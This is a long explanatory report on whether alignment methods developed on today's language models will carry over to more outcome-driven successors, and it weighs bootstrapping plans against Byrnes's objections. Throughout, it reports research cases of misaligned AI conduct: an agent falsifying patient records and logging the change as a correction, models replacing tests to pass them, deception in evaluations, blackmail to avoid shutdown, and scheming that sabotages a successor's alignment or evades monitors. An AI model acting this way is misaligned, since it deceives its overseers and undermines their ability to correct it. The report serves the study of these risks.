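# Can Alignment Research on Less Consequentialist AI Be Reused on More Consequentialist Successors?

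## What counts as consequentialist AI, and what could be reused

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. Researchers do most of this work on current language models. Many plans for making advanced AI safe depend on the work still applying to the successor, the next and more capable system, which the current one may help build. An alignment method or result transfers if it keeps working on a different system. Transfer depends partly on how much more capable the successor is and partly on how it decides what to do. Experiments vary the second factor far less often. A system that chooses actions for their consequences may respond quite differently to the same training than a system that mostly does what a person would do in its place.

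### Choosing by outcomes

In this report, an AI is consequentialist if it chooses actions by their expected effects on the world. According to *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, such a system must forecast the outcome of each available action and have preferences among those outcomes. It then outputs the action whose forecast outcome it ranks highest. Because forecasts are uncertain, the system needs numerical utilities as well as a ranking, so that it can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

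Calling an AI consequentialist here does not mean that it follows the moral theory that right acts are those with the best consequences. A consequentialist AI may have a trivial or immoral aim, and a model that can defend utilitarianism in an essay may still write the essay without considering how it will affect anyone.

Nor does the word mean "able". A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist about the board, in Arbital's example, and about nothing else. Going the other way, a language model might write a good legal brief simply because lawyers write such briefs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure something close to the difference. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as a fraction:

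(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's own abilities − random result)

In one of the team's tasks, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool, after a separate test of how well it can estimate the height of a single block. Suppose, with invented figures, that random stacking gives 15 cm, the model's tested skill would suffice for 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half the gain over random stacking that its skill allowed. A less skilled model that does its best still scores 1. Most of the models the team tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Those models are long out of date, but separating effort from skill is still useful. A low score doesn't always mean low effort, though, since a model that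 refuses to lie also scores below 1 on a task where lying would raise the result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a caution about measures based on behaviour alone, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability.

Autonomy is distinct from consequentialism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they grade it separately from an agent's causal impact, goal complexity and generality. For example, a payroll system can follow fixed procedures unattended for months, while a chess engine that evaluates every move by its outcome may still need a person to prompt it.

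Consequentialism also comes in degrees. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of future human-level AI, distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, or long after, from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes's earlier essay, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, illustrates the difference. An AI that prefers humans to *wind up* in control could take power now and hand it back much later, which would violate a preference for humans to *remain* in control. A system can have both kinds of preference, as people do. It could score each plan on how well it achieves some later result and on whether humans stay in control throughout, then pick a plan that does well on both.

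It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which sort of preference it has. Byrnes discusses a standard example of self-defeating behaviour, in which a diner keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and goes round in circles. The payments are a waste if the diner cares about which pizza arrives in the end, but not if the diner enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, and they look the same in both cases.

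### An honest report or a falsified one

Suppose an AI has to get a project approved. It can file an honest report, which succeeds 60% of the time, or a falsified one, which succeeds 90%. Approval is worth 1 and rejection 0.

An AI that cares only about approval will falsify a report if doing so raises its chance of approval from 0.6 to 0.9. It would also falsify for a rise to 0.61, because it gives honesty no weight either way. If there is a chance *p* that someone later discovers the falsification, and discovery is as bad for the AI as losing two approvals, then falsifying is worth 0.9 − 2*p*. This is less than 0.6 when *p* is above 15%, so the AI reports honestly only while checks keep the chance of discovery above that level.

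An action-based preference is a preference about what the AI itself does, such as not lying, whatever the later outcome. Suppose a second AI subtracts a penalty *c* from any plan in which it falsifies something, whether or not it would be caught. With *c* at 0.5, falsifying is worth 0.4, so the AI reports honestly even when nobody will ever check, and accepts that four projects in ten will fail. It can still plan. For example, it may collect better data or prepare answers to likely objections, and it chooses among these by how much they help. So it is consequentialist about most of the job, with a restraint only on falsifying. That restraint holds only while *c* is larger than the gain from falsifying. If approval were worth 10 instead of 1, falsifying would gain 3, and a penalty of 0.5 would no longer prevent it. An AI that rejects falsifying plans before comparing any options would not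 falsify however large the gain.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests real models in much this position. In one scenario, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. The agent can invite the 30 and miss the quota, or it can rewrite the records. One model, Minimax-M2.7, replaced all 25 values with made-up ones under the cut-off and logged the change as a data quality correction. Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs with intentional violations of this general kind ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. These rates measure how models behave under pressure to hit a target, not how they reach their choices. A model that falsifies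 records because it reads the quota as an order is counted the same as one that does so after weighing the outcomes.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) comes closer to varying only how strongly the outcome drives a model. It gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a workplace rule. Each model did the tasks with and without a push to persist, so its ability was the same in both conditions. The push consisted of instructions to see the work through and automated messages sending the agent back whenever it stopped early. With the push, violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and nearly all came after the agent had been shown the rule. But where the rule appeared mattered more than the push. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, violations were only 4.7% without the push and 8.5% with it. The location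 of a rule should make little difference to a system that aims only to finish the task. The models look more like instruction-followers that give some instructions too much weight, which is a reason not to treat every broken rule as a sign of consequentialism.

### Why outcome preferences bring power and danger together

The project example also shows a reason to build consequentialist systems. An AI that considers every possible report will, by its own estimate, win at least as much approval as one that rules some reports out, because the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller set drawn from it. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about a future result will produce more of it than one that also cares whether humans stay in control.

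The trouble comes when the AI has more options. Besides writing a report, a more capable AI might get hold of a reviewer's login, acquire more computing time to strengthen its case, or prevent anyone from shutting it down before the committee meets. Each of these raises the chance of approval for this project, but would also help with almost any other aim. Instrumental convergence is this tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) lists some of the usual means, including gaining resources and keeping other agents from modifying the system, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The action-based preference in the example offers only partial protection, because it forbids falsifying reports but not taking a reviewer's login.

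Researchers disagree about how much follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Nick Bostrom's standard statement of it combines two claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe need the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no argument that establishes it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea. Tarsney holds that treating power as a convergent goal gets something important right, and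 that doing so is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's bank example bears directly on reuse. An agent's other values keep a useful means from becoming an actual plan, so the argument is reassuring only if those values are present and weigh enough. As evidence that they might be, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every human a tumour to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak support, since Li and colleagues found that models often carried out runs they afterwards judged unethical. However, doctoring a patient file is far less extreme than taking over the world, and Thorstad is denying the extreme claim.

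Mathematical work supports the link between instrumental convergence and preferences about outcomes in particular. Alexander Turner shows in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* that instrumental convergence disappears for generic preferences over an agent's whole history of actions and observations. A randomly chosen preference of this kind gives the agent no general reason to stay switched on. But training does not pick preferences at random, so the result does not show which ones a real system will end up with. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, expects instrumental convergence where preferences about the future are "the main event" in an agent's decisions and not just a tie-breaker.

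### Where training rewards outcomes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Each correction depends on whether the guess matched what the writer wrote, not on anything that happens in the world afterwards. The trained model can then produce text of its own. Byrnes stresses how strange it is that observing what people write in some context leads directly to writing it, without any wish to imitate them. This is imitative learning, which means gaining abilities by reproducing what humans would do in a similar situation. It can still bring in some consequentialism, because people plan, and an AI that imitates a person planning must, on Arbital's account, represent the planning somewhere inside itself. The planning it learns this way is human planning, with human habits and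 scruples.

The later stages use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In RL from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Because the reward depends on how the answer looks to raters, it can discourage an act for its own sake. For example, a rater can mark down a falsified report whether or not the report would have won approval, though a falsification that raters miss may still earn the full reward.

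RL on verifiable tasks is the stage that most plainly rewards outcomes, because its reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test that a program has to pass or a known correct answer. If the check in the project example were approval itself, 90 out of 100 falsified reports would earn the reward, compared with 60 out of 100 honest ones. Byrnes describes a similar pattern that really occurs, in which a model being trained to write code can score full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Better checks can close particular loopholes. A 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes these later stages as a "thin layer" of consequentialism so far, though that depends on Byrnes's contested view that the models' abilities come mostly from pretraining.

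Rewarding a system for outcomes does not guarantee that it will choose actions by predicting their outcomes. Arbital uses the term pseudoconsequentialism for systems that behave as if they make such predictions but have no explicit forecast. A program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat the movements that won before. Natural selection shaped animals to reproduce, but it did not adjust when humans began to use birth control. The difference shows when circumstances change, as they certainly will between one generation of AI and the next. A system that acts from habit carries on as before, while one that plans looks for a new way to reach the same goal.

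### What might carry over

Developers might reuse any of four things from today's alignment work on successor models. One is a training method. If a method made the present model honest in its reports, developers could apply it to the successor from the start. This works only if the conditions that made the method work before also hold for the successor. RL from human feedback, for example, needs raters who can spot a bad answer. It also needs a limit on how hard the model optimises against the predicted ratings, because a model that optimises hard finds odd answers that score well without being good.

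If developers build the successor by training the present model further, the successor starts with the dispositions already trained in, such as an aversion to falsifying, but a long course of rewards for success may remove them. A successor built from scratch does not inherit them this way. An AI that is averse only to falsifying things *itself* has no automatic reason to put the same aversion into a successor it helps design.

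The weaker model could also supervise its successor by reading its reports and flagging falsified ones, with these verdicts used as the reward. This doesn't require copying the old model's honesty into the new one, but the old model must stay honest and be able to catch a more capable system's falsifications. A strongly consequentialist successor would have a reason to lower *p*, the chance of discovery, because doing so is another way to win approval. Byrnes also objects that the supervisor may lack the knowledge it needs to judge the successor's decisions. If the successor has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company, its decisions rest on everything it learned in that time, and a supervisor without that knowledge can hardly judge one of them without redoing the whole project.

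Finally, the weaker model could work as a researcher that proposes new alignment methods and runs the experiments. Present methods would then not need to work on the successor. Someone who thinks RL from human feedback is hopeless for strongly consequentialist systems can still expect today's models to help find its replacement. Testing is the weak point, because if only mildly consequentialist systems are available for experiments, a new method may pass every test and still fail on the successor.

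There are three views on the prospects for reuse. The first is that alignment can be bootstrapped, with each AI trustworthy and capable enough to help align a somewhat stronger one. This overlaps with what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". The second, which Byrnes defends in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), is that AI able to go far beyond human knowledge must draw on the full power of consequentialism, and that it will be ruthless by default unless someone invents new alignment techniques. The third is that developers should keep successors from becoming fully consequentialist, because, as Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, safety does not require AI with long-term consequentialist motives that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme.

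## The case for aligning each generation with the help of the last

Supporters of bootstrapping accept that nobody yet knows how to align an AI far more capable than people. But they argue that people need only do the smaller job of aligning a system that can help align the next one.

### From a "minimal viable product" to Superalignment

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, used the personal blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* to propose building a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In software, the term means the simplest version worth releasing. Leike meant an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable AI. Leike argued that humans might be able to build this more modest system even if they can't find a once-and-for-all solution. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try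 many ideas in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew as long as it sometimes produced something useful.

Much of this rests on the claim that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one, which Leike repeated in a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If the claim is right, researchers could pick out the best of a million machine-written ideas. If it is wrong, Leike pointed out, they could not recognise a good human idea either. That reply is weaker than it looks because, as Carlsmith (2025) observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people assessing a colleague's work usually also have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to do it well. They may lack that reassurance about an AI.

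Leike also saw a risk that a system able to do alignment research could speed up other machine learning research even more, because the day-to-day experiments are much alike. He expected AI to take over machine learning research in any case.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) turned the idea into a programme, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team would use AI assistants to judge answers that people find hard to evaluate, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI said its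 existing methods would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on human supervision, so it was counting on the automated researcher to find better ones.

The programme lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (*Fortune*), cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team never built an automated researcher, so its end is little evidence about whether the idea works, but it is a reason to doubt that a company will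 give such work enough chips when its products need them too.

Leike moved to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and kept the plan. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) still describes the goal as a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research, and that those researchers trust more than themselves to do it well. Anthropic has since tested AI agents as automated alignment researchers.

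### Why let AI do the research

Carlsmith's argument starts from the concern that working out how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult research, and there may be little time for it. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow very fast. Human alignment researchers are few and slow by comparison. If safety research still had to move at their pace, it would fall behind unless the problem turned out to be easy or someone held AI development back for a long time. Carlsmith does not want to count on either, but thinks slowing development would remain extremely valuable even if AI were doing the safety research.

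Carlsmith uses Leike's phrase "alignment MVP" for an AI that safely does every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. One argument for building an MVP first is that an aligned superintelligence could do all those tasks, so anyone able to build one could also build an MVP. An MVP may also be possible when building an aligned superintelligence directly is not. But this argument shows only that an MVP is *no harder* to build, and the practical case needs it to be much easier. Carlsmith believes it is, because superintelligence would bring problems of its own, but grants that others may disagree. An MVP that only matched the best humans would make research faster and add more researchers, but it wouldn't bring deeper insight.

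People would not have to trust such a system completely. They could review its research as it appeared and step in when they saw a problem, without approving every experiment in advance. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research.

Consequentialism matters to the argument because of scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must be able to plan, understand its own situation and have long-term goals about outcomes. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but each AI that contributes to it may not need one. For example, developers could reward an AI for a week of careful work on finding which training examples make a model lie, regardless of what anyone later did with the finding. The AI would choose experiments based on what they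 were likely to reveal, so it would be consequentialist about the week's task without having any preference about who controls AI in ten years. Carlsmith is betting that an AI can be highly capable at research without long-range consequentialism, and gives reasons for this but no experiment that tests it.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

Some alignment research is easier to hand over to AI than the rest. Carlsmith calls research *empirical* if experiments can test it, and *conceptual* if people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. In an empirical study, researchers might train a model to write insecure code and find that it becomes misaligned in other ways too. Conceptual work includes describing a danger that no present system poses, or deciding whether a large collection of test results shows that a new system is safe. Carlsmith does not count relativity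 as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because others could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research. Scientists have a good record of telling sound experimental work from unsound, and alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record of reaching agreement, so relying on human judgement of conceptual alignment work is risky.

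The plan is to use extensive automated empirical research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who do not know string theory can use the model to arrive at those results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. If a way of judging works well on questions with known answers, researchers could then try it on questions without them. Researchers can also study how training carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If a model trained on physics problems of difficulty one also does well at difficulty two, that is some evidence about performance at difficulty three, where people may be unable to grade the answers.

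Carlsmith argues that automating conceptual research without first doing a lot of it need not be circular, because a team could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics itself.

The weak point is the inference from how an AI performs on problems people can grade to how it performs on problems they can't. This inference is reasonable if the AI approaches both in the same way. But a scheming AI could do well on the first kind and mislead people on the second, so Carlsmith treats detecting and preventing scheming as especially important here. Mistakes may also be more serious than in other sciences, because a bad argument that a model is safe could lead to irreversible harm, while a bad idea about making models more capable usually wastes a training run.

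### The ladder from Agent N to Agent N+1

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a series of steps. It numbers the agents from 0 upwards in order of capability. At each stage, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1. They also produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the work on Agent N+2. Humans delegate more of the research at each stage.

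The reasoning resembles a proof by induction:

1. Agent 0 is not scheming.
2. If Agent N is not scheming, and Agent N+1 is only a little more capable, then Agent N and human researchers can find a way to keep Agent N+1 from scheming, and can show that it worked.
3. So no agent in the series schemes, however capable the later ones become.

A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the methods for aligning Agent 1, and the damage would carry over to later agents. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming, and added that if AI reached expert level at research soon, the systems that did so might be trained in much the same way. The plan also depends on a small gap between successive agents. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that Agent N will then be able to do whatever new research Agent N+1 requires. They criticise the plan, arguing that unnoticed research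 errors could make it fail even if no agent schemes.

To help align its successor, a model must do good research as well as refrain from scheming. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe two lines of defence that Google DeepMind has in mind for advanced AI. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and limit its access to other systems so that it cannot do severe harm. Shah and colleagues think only the first defence makes bootstrapping possible, because an aligned model "will 'try its best'" at aligning its successor. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from stealing its own code, but would not make it do good research, and people may struggle to tell whether novel research has been sabotaged.

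This requirement is in tension with Carlsmith's hope of using AI researchers that lack long-term goals. An agent that cares only about finishing this week's experiment may do it honestly and still miss a flaw that will matter two generations later. An agent that cares about how its successors turn out is more likely to look for such flaws, but it then has a long-term goal, which is one of the requirements for scheming. Human supervisors could reduce this tension by setting the long-term aims themselves and giving each agent a limited task, but they would have to understand the research well enough to choose the tasks.

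### Why the gap might stay small

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is roughly continuous, meaning that gradual increases in computing power, data and research effort will not produce large jumps in general abilities. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each new system, correct mistaken assumptions as they appear, and prepare only for the abilities that might arrive over the next few increases in scale. Shah and colleagues defer work on superintelligence and on the possibility that a model's goals drift as it reasons.

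The assumption of continuous progress allows for surprises if they are rare and confined to narrow skills, and if no model goes from complete inability to reliable success in one step. It also allows for very fast progress in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort rises sharply, and a year's progress might take a month. In the team's terms, this can still be continuous, because ability keeps pace with effort. Safety research keeps up only if AI speeds it up by a similar amount, and its human reviewers do not get any faster.

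There is decent evidence for the assumption. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a language model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, with a twentieth of the computing power needed to train the model itself. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but on most tasks where researchers have reported sudden improvement, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90%, and both of the examples they give involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. Much of this evidence comes from scaling up pretraining, and all of it concerns ability. Benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether a model got its answers by imitating experts or by weighing outcomes, so scores could rise smoothly even if the way models decide changed abruptly.

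### Ten steps at 95%

Even if each step is likely to succeed, the whole sequence may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. To have a 90% chance overall, developers would need about a 99% chance at each step.

Smaller gaps between generations reduce the overall risk only if the risk at each step shrinks faster than the gap does. Doubling the number of steps to twenty and halving the risk at each still leaves the chance of success at about 60%. If halving the gap cut the risk at each step to a quarter, the chance would rise to 78%.

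The answer also changes a great deal if the risk varies along the way, if the steps share a cause of failure, or if developers can repair a failed step:

| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance of getting through all ten |
|---|---|
| 5% risk at each, independent | 60% |
| Risk starts at 5% and halves at every step | 90% |
| Risk starts at 5% and rises by 2 percentage points at every step | 22% |
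| 5% risk at each, but all ten stand or fall together | 95% |
| 5% risk at each, independent, and developers catch and repair four failures in five | 90% |

Later steps could be easier because each agent is a better researcher than the one before and starts with everything its predecessors found out, but they could also be harder because people understand less and less of the research they are meant to check. The overview *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The risk at each step can therefore grow even while alignment scores improve.

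Correlation looks helpful in the table because, if all the steps depend on one assumption, only one thing can go wrong. But a shared assumption also makes earlier successes less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current methods fail on strongly consequentialist systems, and that Agent 7 is the first such system. Agents 1 to 6 will turn out well whether or not the methods have this flaw, so after six successes the chance of the flaw is still 10%, although the developers will probably feel much more confident.

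Shared errors can also weaken the checks at a single step. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may all miss it one time in ten if they are copies of the same model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research agents with the same weights and training data are likely to produce correlated work, and that assessors will be overconfident about safety if they treat the agents' findings as independent.

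Catching and fixing misaligned models is the most promising way to improve the odds. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers can learn to do this even if they cannot solve alignment outright. The last row of the table assumes they succeed four times in five. That rate would be hard to reach with a strongly consequentialist system, which has a reason to avoid detection.

Even if the plan had a 60% chance of success, whether to try it would depend on the alternatives. Carlsmith compares it with a long global pause and with using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains that could do the research quickly, and finds neither more comforting.

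### What has to be true of consequentialism

Bootstrapping requires systems to change gradually in how they make decisions as well as in what they can do. Each generation should be only slightly more consequentialist than the last, and signs of trouble should appear while people can still correct the system.

A system's behaviour can change abruptly even when its preferences change gradually. The AI in the earlier example, which has a penalty of 0.5 for falsifying, stays honest when approval is worth 1.6 to it, because falsifying gains only 0.3 × 1.6, or 0.48. When approval is worth 1.7, falsifying gains 0.51 and the AI cheats every time. Developers who tested only at ordinary stakes would have no warning of the change. They could get some by offering much larger rewards in tests than the system will meet in use, provided it treats the tests as real.

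The most encouraging evidence comes from the growth of RL in 2024 and 2025. Leike had worried that this kind of training would produce agents that deceive people in pursuit of their own goals, and early results pointed in that direction. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 frequently cheated on coding tests. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to draw the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Over six months in 2025, each new Claude model did better than the last. Fairly simple additions to training reduced one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero on Anthropic's tests. The problems appeared early and developers reduced them, much as the bootstrapping view predicts. However, audits, like benchmarks, measure only behaviour. The models also became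 more capable during this period, so it is unclear how much of the change in results was due to greater ability and how much to more outcome-based training.

Leike says all this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand the models' output. By January 2026, Anthropic had made little progress on getting models to do well at hard tasks with no clear standard of success. But Leike expected the automated researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, so safeguards could develop alongside them.

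Nobody can ever safely test whether an AI would take over the world by giving it a real chance to do so. Carlsmith answers that people often predict behaviour they have never tested, as when they hand a friend a butcher's knife without expecting to be stabbed. The comparison works if the AI's motives stay the same when its options grow. That assumption is reasonable for a system with firm action-based preferences, but a system that held back only because it expected to fail would behave differently once it expected to succeed.

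Bootstrapping works best if AI becomes an expert alignment researcher while it is still only mildly consequentialist. Carlsmith discusses an opposing view, "if science then scheming", which holds that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans will be a schemer by default. If that is right, people could not trust even the first AI capable of doing the research. Carlsmith thinks developers might still detect and prevent the scheming or, as a frightening temporary measure, extract research from schemers in areas where developers can check the results by experiment.

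## The case that today's methods will fail on consequentialist AI

Steven Byrnes doubts that AI can become an expert alignment researcher while it is only mildly consequentialist. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he accepts that AI tools might make human alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he calls it a chicken-and-egg error to plan on tenfold gains, or on AI replacing the researchers, because only the more dangerous kind of AI could do that much.

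### Two sources of competence

An AI that founded a company and ran it for years would have to find a long series of good actions among a vast number of useless ones, which it couldn't do by luck. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI learned to do what a skilled person would do, or it has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes puts RL and explicit planning in the second group. RL can also produce mere winning habits, as in the Pong example, but it is hard to see how habits alone could run a company.

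The claim that there are only two explanations has little support. When a commenter questioned it, Byrnes replied that hand-written programs can also do impressive things, but that any other promising route to superintelligence would have attracted plenty of researchers by now. Another commenter pointed out that people learn a lot just from being surprised, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. But surprise teaches people what the world is like without telling them what to do about it.

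Byrnes uses the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream, to explain why the source of competence matters. An observer with no social feelings learns from Ahmed that queuing leads to ice cream. It will queue if it wants ice cream, but watching Ahmed doesn't make it want to fit in or be kind to him. Most people want those things because they have innate social drives. A pretrained language model has no such drives, but it imitates human writing, and a person's kind remark is seldom the first step in a plan to betray someone, so the model's kind remarks are mostly harmless too. Byrnes allows for exceptions, since models also learn from fiction and can respond in inhuman ways to unusual prompts.

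Search starts without this advantage. A powerful search for ways to make a person happy might settle on drugging them by force. Penalizing such a system for lying in effect penalizes it for getting caught. Before language models became dominant, researchers who trained RL systems often saw milder cases, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes calls such systems ruthless, meaning that they are indifferent to people's welfare and to norms except where these affect their own goals, though this indifference is harmless in a chess program.

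Humans are an obvious counterexample, since they make long plans and invent new sciences, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and credits the social instincts that evolution built into the brain. Byrnes thinks something equivalent for AI "probably exists", but nobody knows how to write it. The human case doesn't prove that it is possible, because a decent character might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

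One commenter thinks developers could get the same result without copying the brain. The commenter argues that people evolved to be decent partly because others avoided cheats, so equally capable AIs could judge one another's honesty during training. Byrnes answers that a sufficiently clever ruthless agent can copy any honest behaviour that is rewarded, so this selection is at best neutral between honest agents and ruthless ones. The commenter objects that it is hard to keep up a pretence for years. Byrnes thinks it is hard mainly for people who feel bad about lying, and notes that anyone can switch easily between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. The commenter's proposal would be more promising if the judges could inspect an AI's reasoning, but Byrnes worries that training against what they found would teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

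### Why imitation might run out

Byrnes thinks it would not help for developers to stay with language models, even if imitation is safer. He argues that if the models always depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI eventually will. If someone does find a way to take them further, it will only be by making full use of consequentialism. He expects a new kind of AI that would learn continually from rewards and plan with a model of the world. It would be more like MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, than a chatbot.

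To show what imitation lacks, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans were once in much the same position, and they invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying training data. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up until the project collapsed, so they would have to select ideas by whether those ideas helped achieve some objective.

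Byrnes doubts that models could imitate the way people learn. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has yet invented. Good notes would not be enough either. If a series of able adults who had never studied linear algebra each had one hour to read the last person's notes and add to them, they would never invent the subject, because the ideas take longer than an hour to absorb. These are predictions about what models will be able to do, and recent AI research results may already count against them.

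Byrnes concludes that the models would have to store what they learned by changing their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Human text would then make up a shrinking share of what they had learned from. If each century in the box added as much training as all of pretraining, pretraining would account for a tenth of the total after nine centuries and a hundredth after 99.

A commenter suggested that developers could keep training the models' character, and thought this would more likely than not keep them decent, but was less confident about superintelligence. Continued training would prevent one kind of dilution, because if character training were 5% of each century's learning, its share of the total would tend towards 5% instead of zero. Whether 5% is enough depends on how strongly the other 95% rewards acting out of character.

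### Counting bits in a hard proof

Byrnes thinks present models get nearly all their competence from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* supports this with an example that uses Byrnes's guesses for the chance that a model correctly proves a difficult theorem at different stages of training. One can compare the stages by counting each doubling of that chance as one bit, so a stage that raises it from *p* to *q* adds log₂(*q*/*p*) bits.

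| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| RL from human feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL on verifiable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, slightly below Byrnes's headline estimate of 99%. The share depends on the starting chance, which mostly reflects the length of the proof. If a network with random weights picks each fragment of text from 100,000 possibilities, its chance of producing a particular proof of 100 fragments is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. In that case pretraining supplies over 99% of the bits, but many of them go into learning to write sentences and equations. The last two stages still make success 300 times more likely, which is enough to turn a useless assistant into a useful one.

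Byrnes also argues that the later stages of training change the weights much less than pretraining does. RL from human feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining, and RL on verifiable tasks uses most of its computing power to generate attempts, with relatively few updates.

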